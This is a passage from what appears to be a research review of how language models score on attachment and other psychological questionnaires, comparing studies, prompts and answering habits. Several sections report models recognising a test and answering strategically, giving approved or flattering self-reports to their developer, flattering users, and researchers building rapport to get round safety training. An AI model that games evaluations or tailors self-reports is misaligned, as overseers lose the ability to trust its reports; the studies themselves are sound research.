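Claude Opus 4.7 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite both have the label "secure", but their answers are spread very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 2.6 with a spread of only 0.5, which is possible only if nearly all its answers, after flipping, were 2s and 3s. It mildly rejected almost every worry on the list. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite averaged 4.0, but many of its answers were near the two ends of the scale. It strongly endorsed some worries and strongly rejected others, so its average describes few of its answers.

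The spread across runs indicates how likely a result is to repeat. The gap of 1.4 points between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 is many times larger than that spread, so repeating the test with the same prompts would almost certainly put them in the same order. The gap of about 0.1 between GPT-5.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini is smaller than either model's spread. The published results label one of these two models "secure" and the other "preoccupied", but their individual runs received the two labels in the same proportion.

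Eight of the 32 models changed label at least once in ten runs. Counting each model by its most frequent label instead of its average score would change the labels of GPT-5.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, giving 24 secure and eight preoccupied models. The two counts differ because several models score almost exactly on the boundary between the labels. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating the labels as stable psychological traits.

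The small variation between runs makes the scores look more precise than they are, because every run used the same 18 anxiety items. Fraley and colleagues could have chosen many others. If the 18 were a random sample of possible anxiety items, the uncertainty in GPT-5.2's average would be about 1.4 divided by the square root of 18, or 0.33, and the uncertainty in Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini's would be 0.47. A different but equally good set of items could easily have moved either model to the other side of the line. Claude Opus 4.7 would most likely have stayed on the same side, because its answers hardly varied.

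In the older study, Huang and colleagues also report a plus-or-minus figure, but theirs is the spread across runs. It was 0.9 for GPT-3.5-turbo's anxiety score, compared with 0.12 for a model of the same name in the later study. Only Huang and colleagues shuffled the statements, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Models can produce any of the four styles

Although no models came out as dismissing or fearful, language models may still be able to answer in those styles. *Machine Love* (2023), an early paper on whether language models could support human flourishing, had already tested this with a different questionnaire, the Adult Attachment Scale. When told to answer like someone with a particular attachment style, a model produced the expected scores each time: low on both dimensions for a secure person, high on one for an anxious or an avoidant person, and high on both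 for someone who was anxious and avoidant.

Zhou and colleagues did the same with the ECR-R, using persona prompts that described the four attachment styles. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1.2 for anxiety and 6.4 for avoidance with the dismissing prompt, and 6.6 and 6.8 with the fearful prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo's scores shifted almost as far. Each of the eight combinations of model and prompt produced the intended style in all ten runs, while many of the models were less consistent without a persona.

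GPT-3.5-turbo is preoccupied by default, with an anxiety score of 4.7, but it scored 6.9 when asked to answer as a preoccupied person. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is secure by default, with scores of 3.2 and 2.5, but it scored 1.6 and 1.3 when asked to answer as a secure person. Both models' default scores are much nearer the middle of the scale than the scores they gave when portraying the same style, so the labels "secure" and "preoccupied" exaggerate how far apart the two models are.

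These results show that a model can answer as several different characters, which is evidence against the idea that it scores as secure only because it can't answer any other way. The score shows which character appears when the prompt doesn't specify one, or is at least written to avoid specifying one. That default could matter to users, who mostly talk to a model without assigning it an attachment style.

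### A quiz in Russian

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent set of attachment results not based on the ECR-R. The researchers gave 22 models eleven questionnaires in Russian, covering personality, depression, anxiety, aggression and attachment. Twenty of the models were multilingual, and the other two were Russian models, Yandex's Alice AI and Sber's GigaChat. Each model was given one whole questionnaire at a time and completed it three times at each of several temperature settings.

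Their prompt began, "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire," and asked for the first answer that came to mind. They chose this wording before looking at any scores, because it produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. This wording makes the results even harder to read as a model's view of itself than those of Zhou and colleagues, who at least asked for the model's ordinary way of responding.

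Seventeen of the 21 models with a result scored as mainly secure. GigaChat, Google's small Gemma 3 model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored as fearful, and the larger gpt-oss-120b as preoccupied. DeepSeek-R1 had no result. The paper calls this a refusal in one place but elsewhere attributes most of that model's missing answers to formatting errors, which seems the more likely explanation.

The measure is much weaker than the ECR-R. It is a quiz from a popular book on attachment by Thais Gibson, and the Russian version comes from the book's published translation. The quiz has been validated far less than personality tests in the same study such as the Big Five Inventory, which have Russian versions that psychologists have evaluated on Russian speakers. The paper's text also gives each model's dominant style without the underlying scores, so readers can't tell whether a model labeled "secure"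 scored slightly or much higher on "secure" than on "fearful".

GigaChat gave the most consistent answers across the eleven questionnaires, and Gemma 3 came second. Chance variation between runs is therefore an unlikely explanation for their fearful labels, though the paper doesn't report the consistency of the quiz on its own. Chance is a more plausible explanation for gpt-oss-20b, whose answers were among the least consistent. All four models labelled insecure also had raised scores for depression, anxiety and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Fedorinina and colleagues take this as a sign of a coherent profile, but it could equally come from a single habit, such as readily agreeing with statements about distress.

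The other models also gave answers that suggested distress. Almost all of them scored high on neuroticism on one of the personality tests, including most of those labelled secure. When asked to explain their answers, models often described simulating a hypothetical, psychologically balanced person. The paper acknowledges that such explanations may not reflect how a model arrived at its answers. But they fit the instruction to answer as a human, and a balanced person would presumably be secure.

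A pilot study tested whether chatbots come to resemble the people who use them. Fifteen Russian speakers aged 22 to 33 filled in the questionnaires, then had their usual chatbot do the same. Across all the scales, users' and chatbots' answers were positively correlated. On the attachment quiz alone, there was no significant correlation, and the chatbots scored as more secure than their users. The data do not support the idea that a chatbot takes on its user's attachment style, although a study of only fifteen people could have missed a modest resemblance.

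### What can be compared across the studies?

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in both ECR-R studies. Its anxiety score was 4.0 in the first and 4.7 in the second, and its avoidance score rose from 1.9 to 2.4. OpenAI updated the model several times under the same name, so the two studies may not have tested exactly the same system. Even so, the 0.7 difference in anxiety is more than a quarter of the whole range of anxiety scores among Zhou and colleagues' 32 models. Comparisons between the studies are uncertain by at least 0.7, so the matching scores of 2.8 for GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2026 don't show that nothing changed.

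GPT-3.5-turbo may have scored lower in one of the studies because that study showed it all the statements together. The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests* reports on an experiment in which ChatGPT and Grok, when given a complete clinical questionnaire, often recognised the test and answered strategically. Similar behaviour by GPT-3.5-turbo would explain its lower score, but this is only a possibility because the comparison involves a single model and the studies differed in several other ways.

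The Russian results are even harder to compare with the English ones. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, none of them about attachment, in both Chinese and English. Changing the language raised some of a model's scores and lowered others, by amounts that differed between models. The models also gave no valid answer to 17% of the items in English and 9% in Chinese. Switching to Russian may well have similar effects, in which case no simple correction could probably convert Russian scores into English ones. Llama 3.3 comes out as secure on a Russian quiz and Llama 3.1 as preoccupied on the English ECR-R, but the model, language, questionnaire and prompt all differ, so we can't tell which of them caused the different results.

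Despite all this, models nearly always report low avoidance on the ECR-R, and their anxiety scores are higher and fall on both sides of the midpoint. The low avoidance appears across developers, model sizes, years and both ways of presenting the scale, which makes it the most secure finding about models' attachment scores. It doesn't establish models' attitudes to people, because a tendency to agree with statements would also lower avoidance scores and raise anxiety scores. People in relationships also report low avoidance, so the pattern isn't unique to models.

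No ECR-R scores seem to have been published for the leading models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The nearest substitute is Zonted's *I Made GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok Take the Attachment Test*, an informal test in a blog post promoting a product. It counts 397 of 400 attempts by four slightly older models as secure, but only Grok's 100 attempts were separate calls to the model. The Russian study includes one of OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6 Luna, which scored as secure on the quiz. From these results, we can only guess that the newest models would also score as secure. Their anxiety scores are harder to guess because GPT-5 and its two immediate successors differed so much.

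## What do models say about users, the public and their developers?

The ECR-R's questions are about a romantic partner, so a low avoidance score doesn't show whom, if anyone, a model is comfortable with. In practice, it matters more how a model regards the user in the current conversation, people in general, and the developer that trained it. These attitudes can differ, just as a nurse can like her patients, think poorly of people in general, and be angry with her hospital. Researchers have mostly studied the three separately and with very different methods, including questionnaires, decisions about fictional strangers, and simulated therapy.

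### Beliefs about people in general

One of the scales that Huang and colleagues gave their five models in 2023, the Implicit Culture Belief scale, is about people in general. Its eight statements, rated from 1 to 6, concern how far ethnic culture fixes who a person is. One is that culture determines what someone will be like and that "not much can be done to change the person". A low score indicates a belief that people can change through effort and learning.

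| Respondent | Implicit Culture Belief |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 3.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.6 |
| Students in Hong Kong | 3.7 |

GPT-4 scored more than two standard deviations below the students, who were about to leave on international exchanges. Huang and colleagues conclude that language models are fairer than the average person to people of different ethnic groups. The scale can't support that conclusion, because it measures whether someone believes character is fixed, and a person can believe that everyone is able to change and still treat foreigners badly. LLaMA-2-7B also answered almost exactly as the students did, so the result doesn't hold for language models in general. Disagreeing with the scale's statements is also plainly the answer that looks good.

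### Trusting and liking strangers

Models' decisions about particular people test their even-handedness better than their general statements do. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, ran 43,200 simulated conversations with five OpenAI and Google models, including GPT-5. In each, a user described a fictional person and asked for advice. The person was a senior manager at the user's company, a friend who wanted a loan to start a business, a friend setting up a nonprofit, a trip instructor or a babysitter.

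The descriptions varied three traits that psychologists regard as the basis of trustworthiness: competence, benevolence (meaning well towards others) and integrity. Each trait was either high or low. The descriptions also varied the person's gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), which made 144 combinations. Each model received every combination twelve times. The model first gave its opinion of the person, then expressed its trust as a quantity, such as the size of the loan or the number of hours to leave a child with the babysitter. Finally, it rated the person on the three traits. About 1,000 people, 200 for each scenario, answered the same questions.

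Psychologists usually define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another person does. A model that recommends a babysitter is not vulnerable, because the user's child bears the risk. Lerman and Dover therefore call the model's trust "emulated". Their results describe the advice a model gives one person about another.

The table shows how closely trust followed each trait, as correlations, for GPT-5 and for people.

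| Scenario | Competence: GPT-5 / people | Benevolence: GPT-5 / people | Integrity: GPT-5 / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | .64 / .68 | .35 / .53 | .64 / .73 |
| Loan | .61 / .18 | .13 / .01 | .40 / .11 |
| Donation | .27 / .02 | .21 / −.05 | .27 / .02 |
| Trip instructor | .52 / .47 | .40 / .42 | .46 / .45 |
| Babysitter | .83 / .48 | .51 / .37 | .80 / .43 |

Competence and integrity generally mattered more than benevolence to both the models and people. Lerman and Dover describe the models as more extreme and more consistent than people, but this only partly fits GPT-5. Its trust followed the three traits more closely than people's did for the loan, the donation and the babysitter, about as closely for the trip instructor, and less closely for the manager. The models differed more clearly from people in how separate they kept the three judgements, since people who thought someone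 competent also tended to think them kind and honest. The models rated the traits in the same conversation in which they had just decided how far to trust the person, which may have inflated the correlations.

The differences by age, religion and gender were largest where money was involved. Most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. A Jewish borrower got $2,000 to $14,000 more than a Christian one, depending on the model. In the donation scenario, a 60-year-old got up to $1,700 more than a 20-year-old. The differences were mostly small in the babysitter and trip scenarios, although one Gemini Flash model trusted a 60-year-old trip instructor less than a 20-year-old. In the manager scenario, only GPT-4o mini showed much bias.

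Lerman and Dover found weaker and less consistent demographic effects in people than in the models. Part of this difference may be statistical. Each model produced 1,728 answers per scenario, compared with about 200 from people, and people's donations varied so much that even competence didn't predict them. The study could therefore have missed a human bias as large in dollars as the models'. The models' biases still matter, because a single model may advise many lenders. They also suggest that a low score for belief in fixed ethnic character is weak evidence of fair treatment, although the study didn't test GPT-4, which had the lowest score.

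Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, had 34 models rate 12 fictional undergraduates on five statements about how likeable they were and whether they would make good friends. The researchers varied ten characteristics, including attachment style, warmth, authenticity and ways of handling conflict, to make four students socially attractive, four mixed and four unattractive. The models gave these groups average ratings of 6.2, 4.7 and 2.9 out of 7, and ranked the 12 students in nearly the same order.

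The models differed more in how much they liked the students overall. The harshest model gave the same 12 students an average of 3.9, and the most generous gave them 5.1. This is the closest the study comes to finding a difference in attitude to people in general, but a model that prefers high numbers would produce the same result as one that likes people more.

198 people and 14 of the models rated six of the profiles, shortened and rewritten as employees. The two groups ranked the employees in much the same order, but the models rated the attractive ones about half a point higher than people did and the unattractive ones about half a point lower. The models also judged one employee, called Theo or Thea, more harshly than people did. This employee showed limited emotional warmth and wasn't always available, but a single profile is only weak evidence that models penalise distance more than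 people do. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the first drafts of the profiles, and the researchers acknowledge that the cues may have been clearer than in real self-descriptions.

Swapping male and female names and pronouns made no significant difference to the models' ratings or to people's. The loan scenario did show a gender gap, but the tasks and most of the models were different, so the two results don't conflict. Together they suggest that a model's bias towards a group depends on the task, so a single score for "attitude to people" could hide much of this variation.

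### The person who wrote the prompt

*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) studied the impressions models form of the user, rather than of fictional people, from a single message. It used warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on those intentions), two dimensions that psychologists have found central to first impressions. It tested two Llama models and OLMo-2, all small, openly available models with one to eight billion parameters.

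The researchers first had each model write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then sent these messages back to the model as if a user had written them, and asked for its impression of "me". The model had to choose between warm and cold, or between competent and incompetent. The researchers counted an answer as consistent if it matched the traits behind the message.

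The answers were consistent only 48–57% of the time, which is close to guessing, because the models nearly always called the user warm and competent. When the question was about "the author of the following text", consistency rose to 60–81%. The models could therefore tell at least some cold messages from warm ones, but didn't do so when judging the person asking. Versions of the models without post-training were also inconsistent, but they didn't necessarily favour positive answers, so Deas and McKeown suspect that post-training produces the flattery.

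They then looked at the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the activations, to predict whether the imaginary user who wrote a message was warm or cold, or competent or incompetent. The best probes were right about 80–90% of the time for warmth and 75–85% for competence. In a separate check, four human readers mostly agreed with the models about which messages seemed warmer or more competent.

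The probes also predicted how the models treated real users. Deas and McKeown applied them to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. Users whose messages scored as warmer and more competent received better answers, as graded by a larger model, while those whose messages scored as less competent received answers with more hedging. The probes also scored messages in African American Language (a variety of English associated with, though not exclusive to, African Americans) as much less competent and slightly less warm than matched messages in the English of white Americans.

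A questionnaire would not have detected any of this. If a model describes every user in the same favourable terms, its answers don't show how its treatment of users varies. A relationship scale about "the user" could easily have the same problem, with every model giving high ratings for trust and respect.

The probes show that information about warmth and competence is present in the activations, but a model may not use everything a probe can find there. A muddled or hostile message may also be harder to answer well, whatever impression it creates, and the analysis controlled only for the length of messages and answers. To show that the impressions cause the difference in the answers, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the answers change. Deas and McKeown treat "impression" as an analogy and don't suggest that the models actively perceive anyone. It is still unknown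 whether much larger models work the same way.

### Developers, as described to a therapist

The most striking statements about developers come from an experiment that treated models as therapy clients. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure, called PsAIch, to ChatGPT (GPT-5), Grok and Gemini 3 for up to four weeks each.

In the first stage, the researchers played the therapist and asked the models questions written for human clients, about early years, relationships, unresolved conflicts, self-criticism and hopes for the future. They responded with reassurance, such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist," to build trust, partly so that they could later use it to try to get round the models' safety training. In the second stage, they asked the models to complete more than twenty standard self-report scales as the same client. The scales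 covered anxiety, depression, shame, empathy, personality and other subjects, but included no attachment scale.

Grok described its "early years" as exhilarating but disorienting, and spoke of hitting "invisible walls" when it wanted to explore. Gemini went much further, comparing reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards the answers it prefers, to an adolescence under "Strict Parents". It called red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving, "gaslighting on an industrial scale". It also concluded that warmth from users is often a trap, and said it now analyses why people ask their questions. ChatGPT was more guarded and talked more about its users than about its training. The researchers tried the same with Claude, which repeatedly refused to play the client and turned the conversation to the researchers' wellbeing.

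The scale results depended heavily on how the researchers presented the items. The table gives scores on the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. In humans, a score of 10 counts as moderate anxiety and 15 as severe.

| Model and mode | One item at a time | Whole questionnaire at once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, instant | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
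| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

When given whole questionnaires, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the test and reported few symptoms or none. Gemini didn't do this, and both of its versions reported more anxiety on them. Some of the paper's discussion describes ChatGPT as scoring higher on whole questionnaires, but the GAD-7 scores and the paper's summary show the reverse. Recognising the test can't explain every low score, since ChatGPT in instant mode scored 0 either way.

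Khadangi and colleagues argue that the answers go beyond role-play. They propose that some models have learned a description of themselves as distressed and constrained, and that this description is stable enough to affect how a model treats people. They call it "synthetic psychopathology", but don't claim that the models suffer. Their evidence is that the models returned to the same few events across dozens of questions, their stories matched their scale scores, each model had its own character, and the central story persisted when the prompts and modes changed.

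The obvious objection is that treating a model as a therapy client prompts it to talk like one. Khadangi and colleagues concede much of this. The models learned from therapy blogs and trauma memoirs, so it would be surprising if they couldn't produce a plausible client. The models can also draw on public descriptions of how developers train chatbots, and asking a client about its early years strongly encourages them to combine the two. The researchers never told Gemini that it was traumatised, but their questions about unresolved conflicts presupposed that it had some.

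This reply weakens the first two reasons most. A client who has already blamed strict parents will naturally mention them again, and a model asked to fill in scales as that client should give matching scores. The Week's *Can AI feel distress?* (2026) reports that the researchers left breaks of hours or days between sessions, but the earlier conversation stays in the model's context if a session resumes in the same chat. The anxiety score also falls from 12 to 0 when the items are given together, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of stability.

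The differences between models are better evidence. The same questions drew an elaborate story of injury from Gemini, a milder one from Grok and a refusal from Claude, so the frame alone doesn't determine the answer. But the models could differ only in how readily they take up a role. A useful control would ask the same models about their training in another frame, for example as an employee recalling a good apprenticeship. If Gemini still described its developers as harsh parents, the case for a learned self-description would be much stronger. The ECR-R results suggest it might not. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model in the same family, had the lowest anxiety and avoidance scores of the 32 models Zhou and colleagues tested, which is hard to reconcile with the view that warmth is a trap.

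### What developers report

Some developers now interview their own models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety, includes a welfare assessment. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reports that Claude received 20 hours of psychiatry as part of this work, so Claude models don't refuse all such sessions.

*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that, in the automated interviews, Mythos rated its situation as mildly negative 43% of the time, neutral 21% and mildly positive 34%. Its recurring complaints included abusive users and its lack of involvement in its own training and deployment. The complaint about training and deployment concerns the developer, while the one about abuse concerns only some users. A model could object to abuse and still be well disposed to everyone else, so these complaints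 don't show its attitude to users as a group. The percentages don't show it either, because Mythos was rating its circumstances rather than the people in them.

Anthropic is also one of the parties the model is asked about in these interviews. It trained the model and may train the next one on what it learns. Employees have reason to be careful when a manager asks what they think of management, and a model can learn similar caution from the answers its developer rewards. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a critical commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, concludes that Opus 4.7 seems to have "learned to give approved answers on self-reports". But the complaints from Mythos show that a developer's own interviews can produce unflattering answers.

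### The missing comparison

No study seems to have used the same relationship scale to ask one model about users, the public and its developer, or to have directly compared a model's attitude to users with its attitude to the public. The results above can't provide these comparisons because they come from different models and different kinds of question: GPT-4's beliefs about culture, GPT-5's advice on loans and Gemini's account of its training.

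The closest substitute is the pair of questions in Deas and McKeown's study, where the models judged the writer of a message more favourably when the writer was the user. These were one-word judgements by three small models, but they show that changing who the question is about can change the answer even when the evidence about the person stays the same. Fedorinina and colleagues were well placed to go further, because the participants in their pilot study had used their chatbots for more than six months through apps with memory features, but the chatbots didn't rate the users.

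The ECR-RS repeats its items for each relationship, so it would be a natural template for such a study if researchers could find items that make sense for a user, the public and a company. The differences between a model's three scores would be more informative than any single score, because a general habit of agreeing with statements should affect all three about equally.

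## Do the scores reflect an attitude or a habit of answering?

A model can get a given attachment score without having any particular attitude to people. It may tend to agree with statements, favour answers that look good, prefer certain numbers, or answer as a character that the prompt suggests. These habits affect the two dimensions of the ECR-R differently, so the published scores are enough to test for some of them.

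### Agreeing with everything

Reverse keying does little to cancel out acquiescence on the ECR-R, because the reversed items are unevenly divided between the two scales. In the scoring instructions from Fraley and colleagues, 2 of the 18 anxiety items and 12 of the 18 avoidance items are reversed. A respondent that gives the same answer k to all 36 items therefore scores (16k + 2(8 − k)) / 18 for anxiety and (6k + 12(8 − k)) / 18 for avoidance.

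| Answer to every item | Anxiety | Avoidance | Label with a cut-off at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 5.00 | dismissing |
| 3 | 3.22 | 4.33 | dismissing |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | secure |
| 5 | 4.78 | 3.67 | preoccupied |
| 7 | 6.33 | 3.00 | preoccupied |

A respondent who answers 5 to every item agrees both that they often worry about a partner not wanting to stay and that they rarely worry about a partner leaving. These answers contradict each other, but the respondent is still labelled "preoccupied". Switching every answer from 3 to 5 changes the label from "dismissing" to "preoccupied", even though the respondent hasn't expressed any view about relationships.

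A habit of agreeing, known as acquiescence, raises anxiety scores and lowers avoidance scores, which is the pattern models show. In a review of earlier research, Contreras describes acquiescence as pervasive in models' answers to human personality questionnaires. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect in people is about 10%, and notes that an earlier study tested models for it on only 176 questions.

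Constant agreement can't fully explain the scores, however. Even a model that answered 7 to everything would score 3.00 for avoidance, and 27 of the 32 models tested by Zhou and colleagues scored below that. To score that low, a model has to rate statements about being comfortable with closeness higher than statements about being uncomfortable with it, so its answers must depend at least partly on what the items mean.

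A milder habit of agreeing could still explain why models score higher for anxiety than for avoidance, but not why they score below the midpoint on both. If the habit raised every answer by the same amount, each extra point of agreement would add 0.78 to the anxiety score and take 0.33 off the avoidance score. The 32 models average about 3.4 for anxiety and 2.5 for avoidance, so a habit worth roughly 0.85 points would account for the entire gap. Without it, both averages would be about 2.8, which is still below the midpoint.

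Acquiescence also does not explain well why models differ from one another. If models differed only in how readily they agree, their anxiety and avoidance scores would have a strong negative correlation. Across the 32 models, the correlation is slightly positive. A habit of agreeing may be hiding a stronger positive correlation, like the one found in people, but models must also differ in some other way.

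The persona prompts, which told models to answer in a particular attachment style, show that models can handle reversed wording. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.9 for anxiety when told to answer as a preoccupied person. Agreeing with every item gives at most 6.33, so the model must have disagreed with the two reverse-keyed anxiety items. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 6.8 for avoidance when told to answer as a fearful person, while giving every item the same answer produces at most 5.00. Without a clear character to portray, these models may treat reversed items less carefully.

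### What would settle the question of acquiescence?

Average scores hide the evidence that is needed. In the table below, two invented models get the same avoidance score from different answers.

| | Average answer to the 6 regular items | Average answer to the 12 reverse-keyed items | Avoidance score | Agreement beyond the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Model B | 3.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

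The last column averages the two kinds of answer and subtracts 4, the midpoint of the scale. Model A's answers balance around the midpoint, as they would if only its avoidance affected them. Model B agrees more readily with both kinds of statement. If researchers had the answers to individual items, they could calculate this figure for every model and check whether it predicts the anxiety score.

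The anxiety half is harder to check because it has only two reverse-keyed items, and both depend on how often something happens: "I rarely worry about my partner leaving me" and "I do not often worry about being abandoned." Zhou and colleagues' instruction about frequency words could cause mistakes on these items. Suppose a model that worries little reads the first item as a statement about worrying and answers 2 instead of 6. If it makes the same mistake on the second, its anxiety score rises by 0.44, enough to change a model at 3.7 from secure to preoccupied. The second item also requires a respondent who does worry to disagree with a denial. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* avoids negative yes/no questions for a similar reason, because it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement.

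A stronger test would pair each of the 36 statements with its opposite and put the two to a model in separate conversations. A model with a settled attitude should reverse its answer, while one that mostly acquiesces would agree with both. Some of this evidence may already be in the answers to individual items that Plisiecki and colleagues released for their 50 models, which include complete sets for the ECR-R from 39 models under the neutral prompt. Their prompt differed from that of Zhou and colleagues, so a low rate of agreement in these data wouldn't fully rule out acquiescence in the scores that Zhou and colleagues published.

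### Giving the answer that looks good

Social desirability would lower both scores, because the answer that looks good on the ECR-R is nearly always the secure one. Unlike acquiescence, it could explain why most models score below the midpoint on both dimensions.

Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show a human-like social desirability bias on Big Five personality questionnaires. According to Contreras, the bias they found grows with a model's capability. If the same were true on the ECR-R, newer and larger models should score as steadily more secure. Zhou and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. The larger Claude models scored lower on anxiety than the smallest one, but anxiety scores rose over three successive OpenAI releases.

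More recently, Fedorinina and colleagues used eleven questionnaires, including one with a lie scale. Lie scales ask about small faults that almost everyone has, such as sometimes losing one's temper, so a person who denies them all is probably giving too favourable a picture of themselves. Eighteen of the 22 models had raised scores on this scale. Fedorinina and colleagues interpret this as a result of alignment, the training that makes models safe and helpful, and suggest that alignment may also explain why most models scored as securely attached.

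Two of the four models without a raised lie score, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, were insecure on the attachment quiz. Of the 17 other models with an attachment result, only Gemma 3 and GigaChat were insecure. This fits the idea that models appear secure because they give flattering answers about themselves, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance among 21 models.

A raised lie score also means less for a model than for a person. A chatbot that denies ever losing its temper may be accurately describing itself, or the even-tempered person it was asked to imagine. The models also did not consistently choose the flattering answer. Almost all scored high on neuroticism, and many reported suspicion and hostility. A general tendency to give flattering answers should have lowered those scores too.

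The ECR-R scores are also too moderate for a strong version of this explanation. When told to answer as a secure person, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave near-perfect answers, but its default scores were much nearer the middle of the scale. Models may aim to look normal rather than perfect. They often described to Fedorinina and colleagues a balanced person who avoids extreme ratings. Such a person would report a few worries and still score as secure, close to the human average.

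Researchers who study people sometimes reduce social desirability bias with factorial surveys. These present short descriptions that vary in several features at once, which makes it harder for respondents to spot the feature being tested. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares such experiments in people and language models. An attachment version could describe partners who differ in reliability, warmth and availability, and ask the model how each relationship is likely to go. It would measure expectations of others better than worry about oneself, so it could replace only part of the ECR-R.

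### A preference for certain numbers

A model might favour the number 5, or options near the end of a list, regardless of whether they express agreement or make it look good. On the usual scale, 5 means mild agreement, and a model that always gives that answer is classified as preoccupied. If the researcher reverses the options so that 1 means strong agreement, 5 means mild disagreement. That answer converts to a 3 on the usual scale, and the model is classified as dismissing.

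Reversing the options would therefore separate a preference for certain numbers from acquiescence, since a model that tends to agree would switch to lower numbers. Zhou and colleagues kept the options in one order, so we can't separate the two using their data. The research that Contreras reviews found that models' self-reports are sensitive to option order and paraphrasing. The earlier test with the Beck Depression Inventory also suggests that the effect differs between models. If it does, a single correction wouldn't work for all of them.

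Repeating the same items is a poor substitute for varying the format. Plisiecki and colleagues' questionnaires happened to repeat three items with identical prompts, and the models gave the same answer both times in only 70.5% of cases. But another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale, and each model's average across them was much more stable, with a correlation of .915 between the two appearances. Averaging removes much of the randomness in single answers but leaves any consistent habit in place, so a model that always leans towards 5 will get very reliable scores.

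### Do the items group together as they do in people?

The ECR-R scores anxiety and avoidance separately because factor analysis, a statistical method for finding items that people tend to endorse together, divides attachment items into these two groups. Both traits are latent, meaning they are not observed directly.

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024) notes that ready-made questionnaires seem a quick way to measure latent traits in models, but were built for human samples. The same items may group differently, or not at all, when models answer them. Contreras cites two studies in which the structure found in people did not reappear, and others in which the Big Five items lacked their usual grouping even though the scales had high internal consistency. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, Münker found that six models' answers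 to a humour questionnaire were largely unlike human patterns, while subsamples of people closely resembled one another.

For the ECR-R, the evidence is harder to interpret. Plisiecki and colleagues analysed the 39 complete sets of answers and kept two factors, the same number as in people. With 39 models and 36 items, the result could change considerably if a few models were replaced. The two factors also may not be anxiety and avoidance. If models' answers depended only on whether an item was regular or reverse-keyed, 28 of the 36 items would still fall into the same two groups as in people, because most anxiety items are regular and most avoidance items are reverse-keyed.

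The other eight items are the informative ones. Six are regular avoidance items, such as "I am nervous when partners get too close to me," and two are the reverse-keyed anxiety items. If the six group with the other avoidance items, models' answers follow the same structure as people's. If they group with the regular anxiety items, the answers follow a simpler division between statements that sound bad and statements that sound good.

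The number of factors proves little, because models' answers can form factors even when the items have no real subject. The study also included the Gavagai scale, which has eight items about a made-up word. "A valid and reliable measure of nothing" describes this scale. Plisiecki and colleagues kept two factors for it too, and the first accounted for 27.9% of the variation in the models' answers, against 28.4% for the first factor of the ECR-R. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a factor reaches a given percentage more easily with the Gavagai scale's eight items than with the ECR-R's 36.

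### One component behind many questionnaires

In their main analysis, Plisiecki and colleagues looked for answering habits that affect many questionnaires at once. They reduced each of 45 questionnaires to one score per model, then found the single dimension that explained the most variation between the 50 models. This dimension, called the first principal component, explained 47.1% of the variation in the scores, and the second component explained 12.0%.

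Of the 45 scores, 32 had a correlation stronger than .50, in either direction, with a single component. Among the strongest were the scores for questionnaires on empathy (.946), mindfulness (.938) and difficulties in controlling emotions (.930), and for one designed to detect socially desirable answers (.910). No single component should dominate to this extent if each questionnaire measured a separate trait. So when two models differ on an empathy questionnaire, most of the difference reflects something that also affects their answers about mindfulness.

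To interpret the component, the researchers had three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rate 300 of the items. How much an item concerned inner life, such as feelings and sensations, helped predict how closely its answers followed the component. How good the item would make a respondent look had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Models at the high end tended to endorse statements about inner experience and unflattering statements, and those at the low end tended to reject them. The researchers call the component the "Pinocchio dimension".

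Together, the six properties that the students rated explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, but the analysis probably understates how closely the component follows the items' content. Seven of the ten strongest negative correlations with the component come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS, and include statements about being hurt by criticism and worrying about poor performance. That questionnaire normally uses 1 for "very true" and 4 for "very false", so a high number probably meant disagreement. This would explain why the items most closely tied to the component look inconsistent.

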